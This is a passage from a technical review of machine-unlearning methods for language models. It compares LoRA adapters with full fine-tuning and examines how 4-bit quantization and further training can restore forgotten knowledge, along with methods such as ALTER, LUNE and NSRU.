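| GradDiff, ordinary LoRA | −3.3 / −13.2 / −13.8 | 58.0 / 37.3 |
| GradDiff, FILA | −1.3 / −11.2 / −16.6 | 59.1 / 41.3 |
| GradDiff, ReGLU | −0.6 / −12.9 / −13.3 | 41.8 / 28.4 |
| Inverted hinge, ordinary LoRA | −2.9 / −14.3 / −16.6 | 54.9 / 39.5 |
| Inverted hinge, FILA | −2.2 / −11.2 / −7.5 | 60.6 / 37.0 |
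| Inverted hinge, ReGLU | −0.7 / −5.4 / −1.1 | 49.7 / 33.1 |

With the inverted hinge loss, ReGLU passed on the 1% and 10% sets but failed clearly at 5%. On WMDP, FILA forgot slightly less on average than an ordinary adapter, which supports the criticism of importance scores. ReGLU also forgot more on WMDP with GradDiff than with the inverted hinge loss, at similar utility, reversing the order of the two losses. One possible reason is that the runner-up token in a specialist text is often another specialist term, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

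Both parts of ReGLU helped. With GradDiff, average WMDP accuracy was 47.7% for ordinary LoRA, 39.9% with the new starting point alone, 40.4% with the penalty alone, and 35.1% with both.

The new starting point also takes less compute, because it needs only forward passes. On Llama-2-7B, FILA took 0.71 GPU-hours to prepare for the 1% forget set and 23.32 for the 10% set. ReGLU took about half an hour for either, or a few minutes with an approximate decomposition. FILA's preparation time is long for a forget set of 400 questions and answers, and it must be subtracted from any time saved in training.

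Xiao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, citing Cha and colleagues' finding that LoRA was as good or better. LoKU did beat full fine-tuning with GradDiff on some measures, but full fine-tuning did better when both used the inverted hinge loss. Whether ReGLU closes that gap is unknown.

### ALTER and the choice of words

ALTER, published in March 2026, selects among words as well as weights. In the design by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ALTER*, several adapters share one A matrix but have separate B matrices:

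$$W=W_0+\Big(B_r+\sum_{d}\omega_d B_d\Big)A$$

Each $B_d$ handles one part of the forget set, $B_r$ handles the retain set, and $\omega_d$ sets how much each $B_d$ contributes. This separation is meant to reduce interference between changes for different subjects.

ALTER sorts tokens by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Chen and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens were mostly connecting words such as "however", while low-entropy tokens carried more of the factual content. ALTER handles high-entropy tokens mainly through the shared matrix and sends each low-entropy token to a single B matrix, where it applies the inverted hinge loss to make the model forget. This should reduce the damage to ordinary language. But a model can also be nearly certain for grammatical reasons, as with "is" after "my name",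 so low entropy alone doesn't identify the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

According to its abstract, ALTER preserves over 90% of model utility, compared with 47.8% to 83.6% for the baselines. The WMDP results support the figure for ALTER. With rank-8 adapters, Llama-3-8B kept 93% of its MMLU score and Zephyr-7B kept 96%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. The range for the baselines doesn't fit these results, because two baselines also kept over 90% of the MMLU score, though they forgot less than ALTER. On Llama-3-8B, an earlier method called ELM kept 92% and reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 33.3% and 26.6%. On Zephyr-7B, the activation-steering method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP kept 99% and reduced accuracy to 30.2% and 27.3%.

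The baselines closest to ALTER are more informative. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary rank-8 adapter cut MMLU from 62.1 to 39.6. Separate B matrices without the entropy rule kept it at 55.3, and the full method kept it at 57.8. Using several matrices therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The entropy rule adds a little more, but training takes 1.25 times as long. The ordinary adapter's score is further evidence that a small update can do a lot of damage.

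ALTER chooses B matrices for each token while the model runs, so a developer cannot simply merge them into the frozen weights. Anyone who receives the model with these matrices still separate can remove them.

### Low-rank and full updates on a deep-unlearning index

More recently, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September, to examine whether a model can still infer a forgotten fact from others. In their example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from knowing that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

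Their Unlearning Effectiveness Score measures what happens to such chains of supporting facts. The researchers first identify chains that the original model knows and that together imply the target fact. They turn each supporting fact into a multiple-choice question, and the chain's confidence C is the model's confidence in its weakest fact. If the unlearned model gets any fact in the chain wrong, or answers "Unknown", the chain scores 1. Otherwise it scores

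$$\frac{C_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A chain scores 0.25 if its confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and −0.4 if its confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The overall score averages these values over the chains for each target and then over the targets, so it can be negative if unlearning leaves the model more confident in the supporting facts.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels on Qwen3.5-27B. In one setting they trained only on the target facts. In the other, they searched for supporting facts and added a small selection chosen to break every chain they had found, which enlarged the forget set to 236 facts. SimNPO in the table is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model:

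| Loss | Targets only: full / LoRA | With supporting facts: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.109 | 0.926 / 0.789 |
| GradDiff | 0.839 / −0.643 | 0.936 / 0.548 |
| NPO | 0.794 / −0.168 | 0.926 / 0.337 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.555 / −0.377 | 0.883 / −0.051 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.083 | 0.905 / 0.141 |

LoRA scored lower in all ten comparisons. The score covers only the facts that support the targets, not the targets themselves, so LoRA's 0.109 under plain ascent doesn't mean that the adapter failed to remove the target facts. An adapter that erased exactly the 100 targets and changed nothing else would score zero. Full fine-tuning scored 0.799, so it also affected related facts outside the forget set. This is useful if those facts would reveal the target, but harmful if a user still needs them.

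The runs with supporting facts are easier to interpret because both LoRA and full fine-tuning then trained on some of the facts that the score depends on. Under gradient ascent, LoRA still weakened the chains less than full fine-tuning did. Its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.900 to 0.622, while the score for full fine-tuning was 0.886. With GradDiff, the reasoning scores were 0.686 for LoRA and 0.880 for full fine-tuning. In both cases, LoRA achieved less of the intended forgetting and damaged reasoning more, much as it had on GPT-Neo with GradDiff.

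Wang and colleagues may not have tuned LoRA and full fine-tuning equally well. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA, which was twice their rate for full fine-tuning but a tenth of what Cha and colleagues had used for adapters on Llama-2-7B. They also don't state the rank. A learning rate that was too low could explain the weak forgetting, but it would not easily explain why the adapter lost so much more reasoning ability.

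## Adapter unlearning after 4-bit compression and further training

The comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning so far tested models without changing them after training. Developers often compress a model before release by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Users of an open model can also compress it or train it further. In the ReLearn experiments, a slight loss of numerical precision was enough to make one NPO model give the correct address again instead of a garbled one, which hints that such changes could undo unlearning.

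At 4 bits the effect can be much larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied ascent and NPO to MUSE with full-precision training and then rounded the weights. Across the methods with a retain term, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten before compression and 83% after it. These are some of the scores on News, each before and after 4-bit compression:

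| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 54.4 | 55.2 / 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 | 55.0 / 46.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 50.1 | 34.2 / 47.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 51.4 | 38.6 / 48.2 |

After 4-bit compression, the NPO model was almost the same as the compressed original. Its knowledge of the retain set also came back, so rounding had undone the damage as well as the forgetting. The plain ascent model still scored zero on all three measures because ascent had already destroyed it. Compression to 8 bits hardly changed the scores. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit rounding errors, restored about as much as plain rounding did.

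### What rounding does to a small update

Four bits can represent sixteen values. If these are spaced evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, they lie 0.0133 apart, and compression moves every weight to the nearest one. If unlearning raises a weight from 0.0210 to 0.0215, both numbers round to 0.0200, so compression erases the change. But a weight that rises from 0.0265 to 0.0270 crosses the midpoint between two of the sixteen values, so its stored value jumps from 0.0200 to 0.0333.

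If the weights are evenly spread, the share that cross a rounding boundary equals the shift divided by the spacing between levels. At 4 bits, a shift of 0.0005 changes about 4% of the stored values, and a shift of 0.01 changes about 75%. At 8 bits, the 256 levels are only 0.0008 apart, so even the smaller shift changes 64%.

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly because developers choose low learning rates to protect the model. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE used a peak rate of 0.00001 and TOFU used that rate or lower, whereas Meta trained Llama-3-8B at 0.0003. They conclude that most weights in the original and unlearned models round to the same 4-bit values.

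The example also shows that this explanation is incomplete. The 4% of weights that do change move by 0.0133, about 27 times the intended shift, so the average change is still 0.0005. Rounding replaces a precise adjustment of many weights with large jumps in a few. Rounding also moves the average weight by 0.0033, more than six times as far as unlearning did. This much noise may undo forgetting that depends on a precise adjustment.

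Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, emphasize this sensitivity. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, the forget loss changed much more steeply than the retain loss. The two explanations are consistent with each other, because an update that changes the forget loss a lot over a short distance must pass through a region where that loss is steep.

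### LoRA and full fine-tuning at 4 bits

If small weight shifts are the problem, adapters might help by allowing larger ones. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, using Llama-2-7B and both parts of MUSE. They combined gradient ascent and NPO each with ordinary training on the retain set or with a KL penalty, then ran the four resulting losses with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. None of these losses gives the model a substitute answer.

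The adapters covered all the linear layers. The search included ranks of 16, 32, 64 and 128, learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007, three scaling factors, and training for five or ten epochs. Abitante and colleagues merged each adapter into the model before compressing it, so the rounding applied to the final weights. They kept the retain term's weight they had chosen for full fine-tuning.

The table gives scores at 4 bits, with full fine-tuning first and LoRA second. The last column gives utility, which is MUSE's score for knowledge of the retain set, before compression:

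| Data and loss | Verbatim recall | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility | Utility before compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, no unlearning | 94.8 | 36.4 | −60.4 | 51.1 | 69.6 |
| Books, GradDiff | 0.0 / 0.0 | 28.8 / 26.4 | −23.7 / −3.8 | 53.8 / 53.2 | 68.7 / 61.9 |
| Books, ascent with KL | 0.0 / 0.1 | 23.6 / 0.0 | −25.7 / −5.9 | 44.1 / 50.3 | 62.1 / 62.2 |
| Books, NPO with retain loss | 41.2 / 20.3 | 25.6 / 36.6 | −58.5 / −58.9 | 50.2 / 58.1 | 60.1 / 59.7 |
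| Books, NPO with KL | 38.7 / 17.0 | 26.0 / 24.3 | −57.9 / −56.9 | 48.5 / 42.0 | 60.3 / 41.8 |
| News, no unlearning | 46.4 | 55.1 | −99.8 | 49.7 | 55.2 |
| News, GradDiff | 42.1 / 40.2 | 48.2 / 48.2 | −99.8 / −99.8 | 40.1 / 44.8 | 49.6 / 47.8 |
| News, ascent with KL | 43.4 / 41.7 | 53.2 / 53.7 | −99.5 / −99.7 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 52.1 / 52.3 |
| News, NPO with retain loss | 23.9 / 37.8 | 47.6 / 49.1 | −87.5 / −99.7 | 44.0 / 46.4 | 48.9 / 48.6 |
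| News, NPO with KL | 22.1 / 28.2 | 46.8 / 48.4 | −87.6 / −95.4 | 44.8 / 40.0 | 48.1 / 40.9 |

The most consistent result is that compression reduced utility less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, in all eight comparisons. With GradDiff on Books, for example, utility fell by 8.7 points with LoRA and by 15.0 with full fine-tuning. At 4 bits, the LoRA model had higher utility in five of the eight comparisons.

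The reported utility gains look weaker alongside the other metrics. The largest is with NPO and a retain loss on Books, where LoRA raised 4-bit utility from 50.17 to 58.10. It also halved verbatim recall, but the LoRA model's score for knowledge of the novels was 36.6, about the same as the compressed original's 36.4. With GradDiff on News, LoRA raised utility from 40.06 to 44.82, but verbatim recall was not much lower in either version, at 42.1 and 40.2, than the compressed original's 46.4.

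With gradient ascent and a KL penalty on Books, LoRA improves privacy leakage after 4-bit rounding from −25.68 to −5.86. This improvement has little to do with compression, because the scores before rounding were already −24.66 without LoRA and −3.67 with it. Rounding made the LoRA model's score slightly worse.

That pair of runs is still the best evidence for LoRA. At 4 bits, the LoRA model scored zero on knowledge of the novels, while its utility of 50.3 was close to the compressed original's 51.1. Zero is probably too low, since a compressed model that had never trained on the novels scored 24.1 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But a developer who mainly wants the material gone would prefer the LoRA model to the fully fine-tuned one.

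LoRA did not help with NPO on News. With a retain loss, verbatim recall at 4 bits was 37.8 for LoRA and 23.9 for full fine-tuning, and LoRA's privacy leakage was also worse. With the KL penalty, LoRA did worse on every measure. Its two knowledge scores barely changed under compression in that setting, but this stability is of little use because the model had forgotten less and lost more utility.

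The full fine-tuning runs mostly do not show the failure that LoRA was supposed to repair. Of their 16 scores for verbatim recall and knowledge of the forget set, 13 fell at 4 bits, two stayed at zero, and one rose by a point. Compression also weakens the original model's memory, so it is fairer to compare each compressed model with the compressed original. By that standard, NPO with the KL penalty did recover some knowledge on News, scoring 72% of the original's score before compression and 85% after. With GradDiff, the share hardly changed on either data set.

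This differs sharply from the earlier results. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on Books, 4-bit compression raised the GradDiff model's verbatim recall from zero to 17.9 and its knowledge of the novels from 2.9 to 33.7. Larger weight changes in the newer baselines could explain the difference, but Abitante and colleagues do not state the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning.

### Low rank or a higher learning rate

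Abitante and colleagues argue that a low-rank update concentrates the unlearning signal, and that adapters can be trained at a learning rate high enough to push weights across rounding boundaries. They also mention that a developer can choose which layers to adapt, but this can't explain their results, because they put adapters in every linear layer. The word "concentrates" could mislead, because the product BA generally changes every entry of the weight matrix, though in a coordinated way.

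The learning rates are also hard to compare. With Adam, each step moves a trained value by roughly the learning rate. Under full fine-tuning at 0.00001, a weight therefore moves by about 0.00001. Now take an adapter of rank 16 with no extra scaling, a learning rate of 0.0001, and entries of about 0.01 in A. Because B starts at zero, the first step changes a merged weight by at most

$$16\times 0.0001\times 0.01 = 0.000016$$

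The adapter's learning rate is ten times as high, but the merged weight moves by only a little more, and by less if the sixteen products partly cancel. Later steps can move it more because both A and B then contribute. Showing that LoRA moves more weights across quantization boundaries would require measuring the merged weights.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of learning rate. Abitante and colleagues don't report which rank they chose, and the comparison includes neither full fine-tuning at the adapters' learning rates nor a series of ranks at a fixed learning rate. They also had 48 combinations of adapter settings to choose from.

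Work on full-rank updates suggests that a higher learning rate can make forgetting survive rounding without a low rank, but with a considerable loss in the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which trains only the parts of the model with the largest forget-set gradients, at rates between 0.00005 and 0.0002, and does not limit the rank of the change. With NPO and a retain loss on Books, SURE reduced verbatim recall at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0, but also lowered utility from 53.2 to 43.2. With GradDiff, it cut 4-bit knowledge of the novels from 33.7 to 4.8, but the model's score on general trivia questions fell from 6.0 to 0.0.

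Wang and colleagues also train selected layers, choosing those with strong forget-set gradients and weak retain-set ones. During training they round the most sensitive rows of weights as later compression would, so that the model learns to forget in the presence of that noise. On News at 4 bits, they compared this with SURE:

| Loss and method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
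|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| GradDiff with SURE | 21.2 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| GradDiff with Wang and colleagues' method | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO with Wang and colleagues' method | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both methods reduced knowledge of the forget set to about 36.0, the compressed retrained model's score, or lower. That model scored 46.5 on the retain set, nine points above the best of these results. By contrast, the LoRA model with GradDiff had good utility on News at 4 bits but forgot very little. The baselines differ too much to rank the two approaches, but neither came close to the retrained model on both forgetting and utility.

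The size of the change most plausibly matters more than its rank, though a low rank may make a larger change tolerable with some losses. Adapters may not help in this way generally, because in the experiments with LoKU, gradient ascent inside an adapter often damaged the model more than full fine-tuning did.

### The optimizer

Robustness also depends on the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning loss fixed and varied the optimizer. With NPO on MUSE, ordinary Adam, 1-bit Adam and Sophia, which also uses curvature, gave similar results before compression. After 4-bit compression with GPTQ, 1-bit Adam preserved forgetting better than ordinary Adam, and Sophia preserved it least.

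The 1-bit version uses only the sign of each update, so every weight moves by the same amount. Lang and colleagues think that training with these crude steps makes the result more tolerant of noise. Step size may also matter. Adam moves a weight less when its gradient keeps changing direction, whereas the 1-bit version always takes a full step, so the weights may end up farther from where they started.

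They also tried zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient without computing it. It measures the loss f at two nearby points along a random direction u:

$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

Here x is the model's weights and μ is a small distance. The average of this expression over many directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which depends on how the model performs when its weights are slightly off. Training on this loss should favour solutions that still work after rounding.

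Zeroth-order training produced the most stable forgetting on Books, but the models forgot less before compression and had the lowest utility. Lang and colleagues therefore alternated it with Adam, ending on a zeroth-order round. This hybrid forgot well, preserved utility, and was more stable under 4-bit compression than Adam or a method designed to find flat regions of the loss.

These results don't test LoRA, but they add the optimizer as another possible explanation that a comparison has to rule out. If changing only the optimizer can make forgetting persist after compression, robustness depends on more than the loss and the number of trainable weights.

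### Forgetting, utility and 4-bit robustness together

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, claim that no method they tested achieved strong forgetting, high utility and robustness to 4-bit rounding together. They trained rank-16 adapters on Llama-3-8B and required an accuracy of at most 0.05 on TOFU's 10% forget set, before and after 4-bit rounding, and at least 0.50 on the retain set. Their method, DurableUn-SAF, simulates rounding in the ascent loss.

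The rounding in their main test differs from that in the MUSE experiments. The frozen model was already in a 4-bit format called NF4, and Khan and Sohel rounded the adapter's own weights without merging them. Because the spacing depends on the adapter's largest values, the update cannot disappear merely because it is small beside the original weights. An appendix instead merges the adapters and compresses the whole model to NF4. In the table, the last column gives accuracy on the forget set before and after that merged compression:

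| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Forget set, rounded adapter | Forget set, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.262 | 0.070 / 0.014 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.510 | 0.151 | 0.043 / 0.003 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.541 | 0.051 | 0.044 / 0.009 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.042 / 0.043 |

SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that are important for the forget set and concentrates unlearning on them. Rounding the adapters restored much of the material forgotten under gradient ascent and GradDiff. DurableUn-SAF stayed below 0.05, but it had lost its knowledge of the retained authors as completely as that of the forgotten ones.

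The conflict is real in these runs, but Khan and Sohel overstate it when they call it structural. With SalUn's published settings, one of three random seeds met all the thresholds, scoring 0.013 on the forget set, 0.564 on the retain set and 0.044 after rounding. The other two missed only the last threshold, at 0.055 and 0.056. In the merged models, compression to 4 bits lowered accuracy on the forget set instead of restoring it, and GradDiff and SalUn were below 0.05 both before and after. (The appendix gives no retain accuracy for those compressed models, so general damage could explain part of the fall.)

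Their theoretical argument doesn't establish the conflict either. If unlearning raises the forget loss by M while moving the weights a distance of at most ρ, the slope must be at least M/ρ somewhere along the way, so a high M and a low ρ imply a steep slope. Rounding could undo much of the forgetting if it happened to move the weights straight down that slope, but moving them in most other directions would undo less. The proof wrongly treats this worst case as the minimum damage that rounding must do.

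The 8-bit results are also suspect. Every method had 0.000 accuracy on the forget set, including an NPO model that scored 0.636 before compression and 0.613 at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 4 bits and should lower accuracy less, so the 8-bit simulation probably broke the models. In the merged models, real 8-bit compression raised forget-set accuracy from 0.070 to 0.110 under ascent and from 0.043 to 0.071 under GradDiff.

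For adapters, how a developer deploys the model matters as much as the number of bits. Rounding a separate adapter is a different operation from rounding a merged model, and a test of one does not predict the result of the other.

### Further training

Compression changes the weights without using the forget set, whereas further training can move them in a consistent direction. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes.

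For adapters, the most direct evidence comes from Khan and Sohel. After brief further training on general instructions unrelated to TOFU, accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.028 to 0.436 under ascent and from 0.011 to 0.222 under SalUn. The 0.436 is well above the 0.262 that rounding the adapter had produced. Accuracy under DurableUn-SAF fell to zero, but that model is a poor test of selective forgetting because it had already lost its knowledge of the retained authors.

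Protection against compression does not necessarily extend to further training. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, 1-bit Adam made forgetting more robust to compression but only occasionally helped when the model was trained further on the forgotten material. Zeroth-order training and the hybrid helped in both cases, including on WMDP, where knowledge of hazardous biology was slower to return.

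These results give no reason to expect a low-rank update to be harder to reverse than a full one. Khan and Sohel trained only adapters, so their figures also can't show whether full fine-tuning would have been harder to reverse.

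## Substitute answers and adapters combined: NSRU and LUNE

ReLearn trained adapters on vague substitute answers but included no full fine-tuning runs for comparison, so its results could not show what the adapters contributed. Two later methods also combine substitute answers with adapters. LUNE, from December 2025, trains an adapter only on false answers. NSRU, from June 2026, trains an adapter to produce a written refusal and to make the original answer less likely, and it restricts the adapter to inputs that differ from the retained data. The NSRU experiments are more informative because they include runs with each of these parts removed.

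### LUNE's negative examples

LUNE stands for LoRA-based Unlearning with Negative Examples. In the version by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE* (a different team from the two Liu groups above), training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)}\left[-\log P_{\theta,\phi}(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

where θ stands for the frozen model, φ for the adapter's weights and y⁻ for a "negative example". They write that this makes y⁻ less likely. It does the opposite, because the negative logarithm falls as the probability rises. If y⁻ were the original answer, the training would reinforce it.

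For a question about the capital of France, LUNE's negative example is "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". LUNE therefore relabels with falsehoods and trains on them by ordinary gradient descent. It resembles AltPO without the training against the original answer, and it also has no retain set.

A language model makes the examples by writing several answers that are incompatible with the fact. A filter removes hedged answers and any that repeat the fact, and a cap on each type of phrasing keeps any one type from dominating.

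The two kinds of example train the model differently. "Lyon" and "Paris" are alternatives after the same opening words, so raising the probability of "Lyon" lowers that of "Paris". Training on the contradiction raises the probability of "not" and teaches the model to write "Paris" after it. Anyone who reads such a denial learns the original answer, so contradictions would protect a home address poorly. The examples Liu and colleagues list for their four benchmarks are all of the first kind, such as Alice working at Google instead of Microsoft, or an invented author writing romance instead of science fiction.

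### What LUNE saves

Liu and colleagues claim that LUNE reduces computation by about a factor of ten, but they support this with formulas and report no running times. In their estimate, the time depends on the number of examples, the number of epochs and the computation needed to pass each example through the model. The adapter barely changes the last of these. The estimated reduction comes from assuming that LUNE needs far fewer examples and epochs than full fine-tuning on a full dataset. Full fine-tuning on the same negative examples would therefore be estimated to take about as long as LUNE.

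The training runs were not especially short either. For TOFU, the setup lists 50 epochs and 4,000 samples, which is the size of the whole benchmark. If the run used all 4,000 samples, it processed 200,000 examples.

LUNE uses less memory than full fine-tuning, but the saving is less than tenfold. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four numbers for each weight. LUNE stores one for each frozen weight and three more for each adapter weight, and the adapter has between 0.1% and 1% as many weights as the model. LUNE's total is therefore just over a quarter of full fine-tuning's, or about 14 gigabytes instead of 56 for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. Both methods also store the intermediate results of each pass, which makes the relative saving smaller.

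### LUNE's results

Success in these tests means that the model's answer no longer contains the target fact. Liu and colleagues measured this on the forget-set prompts and on paraphrases of them. They also measured performance on unrelated tasks, as a percentage of the original model's, and the accuracy of a membership inference attack. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B on TOFU, in per cent:

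| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Utility kept | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 69.5 | 63.1 | 87.2 | 34.7 |
| NPO | 84.7 | 75.6 | 92.2 | 22.2 |
| LoKU | 85.0 | 76.0 | 92.4 | 17.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, compared with LUNE | 86.4 | 77.3 | 89.9 | 26.5 |
| LUNE | 89.0 | 80.8 | 94.4 | 18.0 |
| Yao-Neg, full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 76.9 | 91.2 | 24.1 |
| Yao-Neg, LoRA | 84.2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 24.9 |

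By the paper's own standards, LUNE beat full fine-tuning on every measure and all four benchmarks. But the last two rows suggest that adapters can make results worse. Liu and colleagues derived the Yao-Neg baseline from Yao and colleagues' work, and like LUNE, it trains only on negative examples. They report changing only the use of LoRA, and the LoRA version did worse in all 16 comparisons.

The LUNE paper attributes the method's lead over the LoRA version of Yao-Neg to better-chosen adapter positions, a search over ranks, early stopping and more varied examples. If so, the same choices may explain its lead over full fine-tuning. The paper also gives no separate learning rate for full fine-tuning. LUNE's rate of 0.0002 suits an adapter but is 20 times the peak rate used in MUSE, where all the weights were updated.

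The last column is difficult to interpret. Liu and colleagues treat lower attack accuracy as better, but if half the test examples come from the training data, guessing gives 50%. An attacker who is right only 18% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 82% of the time. On such a test, full fine-tuning's 26.5% would be slightly better than LUNE's 18.0% because it is closer to 50%, though both would be far from it.

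LUNE's success rate also depends only on what the model writes, so a model that answers "Lyon" counts as a success even if it could still easily produce "Paris". None of the four measures tests whether the original answer is still more likely than wrong answers other than the substitute, or whether the model would complete the original answer if given its first few words.

On RWKU, the benchmark of real public figures, the success rate depended heavily on the type of substitute answer. Explicit falsehoods succeeded 88.5% of the time. Hedged statements, such as saying that Paris may not always count as the capital, succeeded 78.0% of the time, and loosely related ones, such as saying that France has many important cities, 65.3%. Utility fell in the same order, from 93.7% to 91.0% and 89.4%. One likely reason is that a falsehood replaces the fact exactly where the model would have stated it,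 while a remark about French cities does not.

The utility score may miss the main risk of this approach. Ye and colleagues found that plain training on false passages about the same public figures made a model much less truthful. LUNE's utility score of 93.7% on RWKU comes from unrelated general tasks, so it gives little information about errors in neighbouring facts.

Liu and colleagues also varied the rank from 2 to 32. Both forgetting and utility improved up to rank 16 and then levelled off, so they recommend a rank of 8 or 16. But when Cha and colleagues tested gradient ascent, a higher rank increased forgetting and usually made utility much worse. The difference fits the argument for relabelling, because its loss has a minimum, so even a larger adapter should stop changing the model once it has learned the new answers. The drop in utility at the lowest ranks is more surprising. Perhaps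 an adapter with only two directions per matrix has to use them for thousands of different falsehoods, and so disturbs other predictions too.

### NSRU's safe answers

NSRU stands for Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning, where "response-specified" means that the developer chooses what the model should write instead of the original answer. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an external language model write a safe answer to each forget-set question before training.

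The answer has two parts. For a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the first part explains that this is personal family information, which a response should not disclose. The second part politely declines and offers to discuss literary themes or cultural insights instead. The design resembles the refusals with reasoning in TRU, one of the methods that Ju and colleagues compare with their own.

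With y⁺ for the safe answer, y⁻ for the original one (the opposite of LUNE's notation) and $y_r$ for the answer to a retained question $x_r$, the loss is

$$L=\ell(y^+\mid x)-\lambda_f\,\ell(y^-\mid x)+\lambda_r\,\ell(y_r\mid x_r)$$

The first term trains the model to give the safe answer, the second applies gradient ascent to the original answer, and the third is ordinary training on the retain set. On TOFU, $\lambda_f$ is 1 and $\lambda_r$ is 0.5.

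The ascent term has no brake like NPO's, so the loss as a whole has no lower bound. In the three-word example, an ascent step on "Ron" combined with an equal descent step towards "her" changes the logits by

$$(-0.10,\,+0.08,\,+0.02)+(-0.90,\,-0.08,\,+0.98)=(-1,\,0,\,+1)$$

The current probabilities cancel out, so the push is the same at every step. "Hermione" no longer gains when "Ron" falls, but training also never slows down on its own. NSRU stops it after 300 steps.

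The difference in answer length shifts this balance towards ascent, because each ℓ averages over the tokens of its own answer. In the published example, the original answer has nine words and the safe answer has about 70, so each word of the original counts nearly eight times as much as a word of the safe answer.

### Keeping the adapter away from retained inputs

LoKU and ReGLU choose an adapter's starting weights, but training can later move the adapter in directions that matter for retained data. ReGLU discourages this with a penalty. NSRU prevents some of it by adding a null-space projection to the adapter's formula. The null space of the retained data contains the directions in which the retained inputs have no component, so an update that responds only to those directions cannot affect retained inputs.

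To estimate the retained directions, Ju and colleagues pass the retain set through the frozen model and record the input to each matrix that will get an adapter. They keep one vector per example, taken from the last token of the question on TOFU and the last token of the text on WMDP. They then use a singular value decomposition to find up to 128 of the strongest directions in these vectors. NSRU protects the fewest of these directions that account for 90% of the group's total squared singular values.

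If U has the protected directions as its columns, the matrix that removes them from an input is $P=I-UU^{\top}$. The adapted weights are

$$W=W_0+s\,BAP$$

where s is the usual constant scaling factor. Only B and A change during training, and P stays fixed. Because P acts on the input before A does, the gradient for A also has no component along the protected directions. After training, a developer can multiply A by P once and store the result as an ordinary adapter.

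A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose all retained inputs lie along the first axis. Then P replaces the first coordinate with zero and leaves the second alone. Let the adapter have rank 1, with A = (0.5, 0.8), B a column containing 1 and −2, and s = 1. The table lists what the adapter adds to the output:

| Input | Ordinary LoRA, BA | With projection, BAP |
|---|---|---|
| Retained, (3, 0) | (1.5, −3.0) | (0, 0) |
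| To be forgotten, (2, 1) | (1.8, −3.6) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Retained, slightly off the axis, (3, 0.1) | (1.58, −3.16) | (0.08, −0.16) |
| To be forgotten, on the axis, (2, 0) | (1.0, −2.0) | (0, 0) |

The output for the first retained input stays the same whatever values A and B take, while the output for the first forget input still changes, but less than under ordinary LoRA. The last two rows show that the output for a retained input with a small component outside the protected direction still changes slightly, and that the adapter cannot change the output for a forget input that lies entirely along that direction.

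In a real model, most retained inputs resemble the third row. In a matrix of width 4,096, NSRU protects at most 128 input directions, or about 3%. The estimate for TOFU also comes only from the ends of questions, whereas the adapter acts on every token, including those in the answer. The retain loss is therefore still needed.

Ju and colleagues cite earlier methods that use projection. AlphaEdit uses it to edit facts, and OPLoRA applies it to LoRA so that a model learning a new task forgets less of what it had already learned. Ju and colleagues' contribution is to combine projection with a substitute answer and explicit training against the original answer.

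### Results on TOFU

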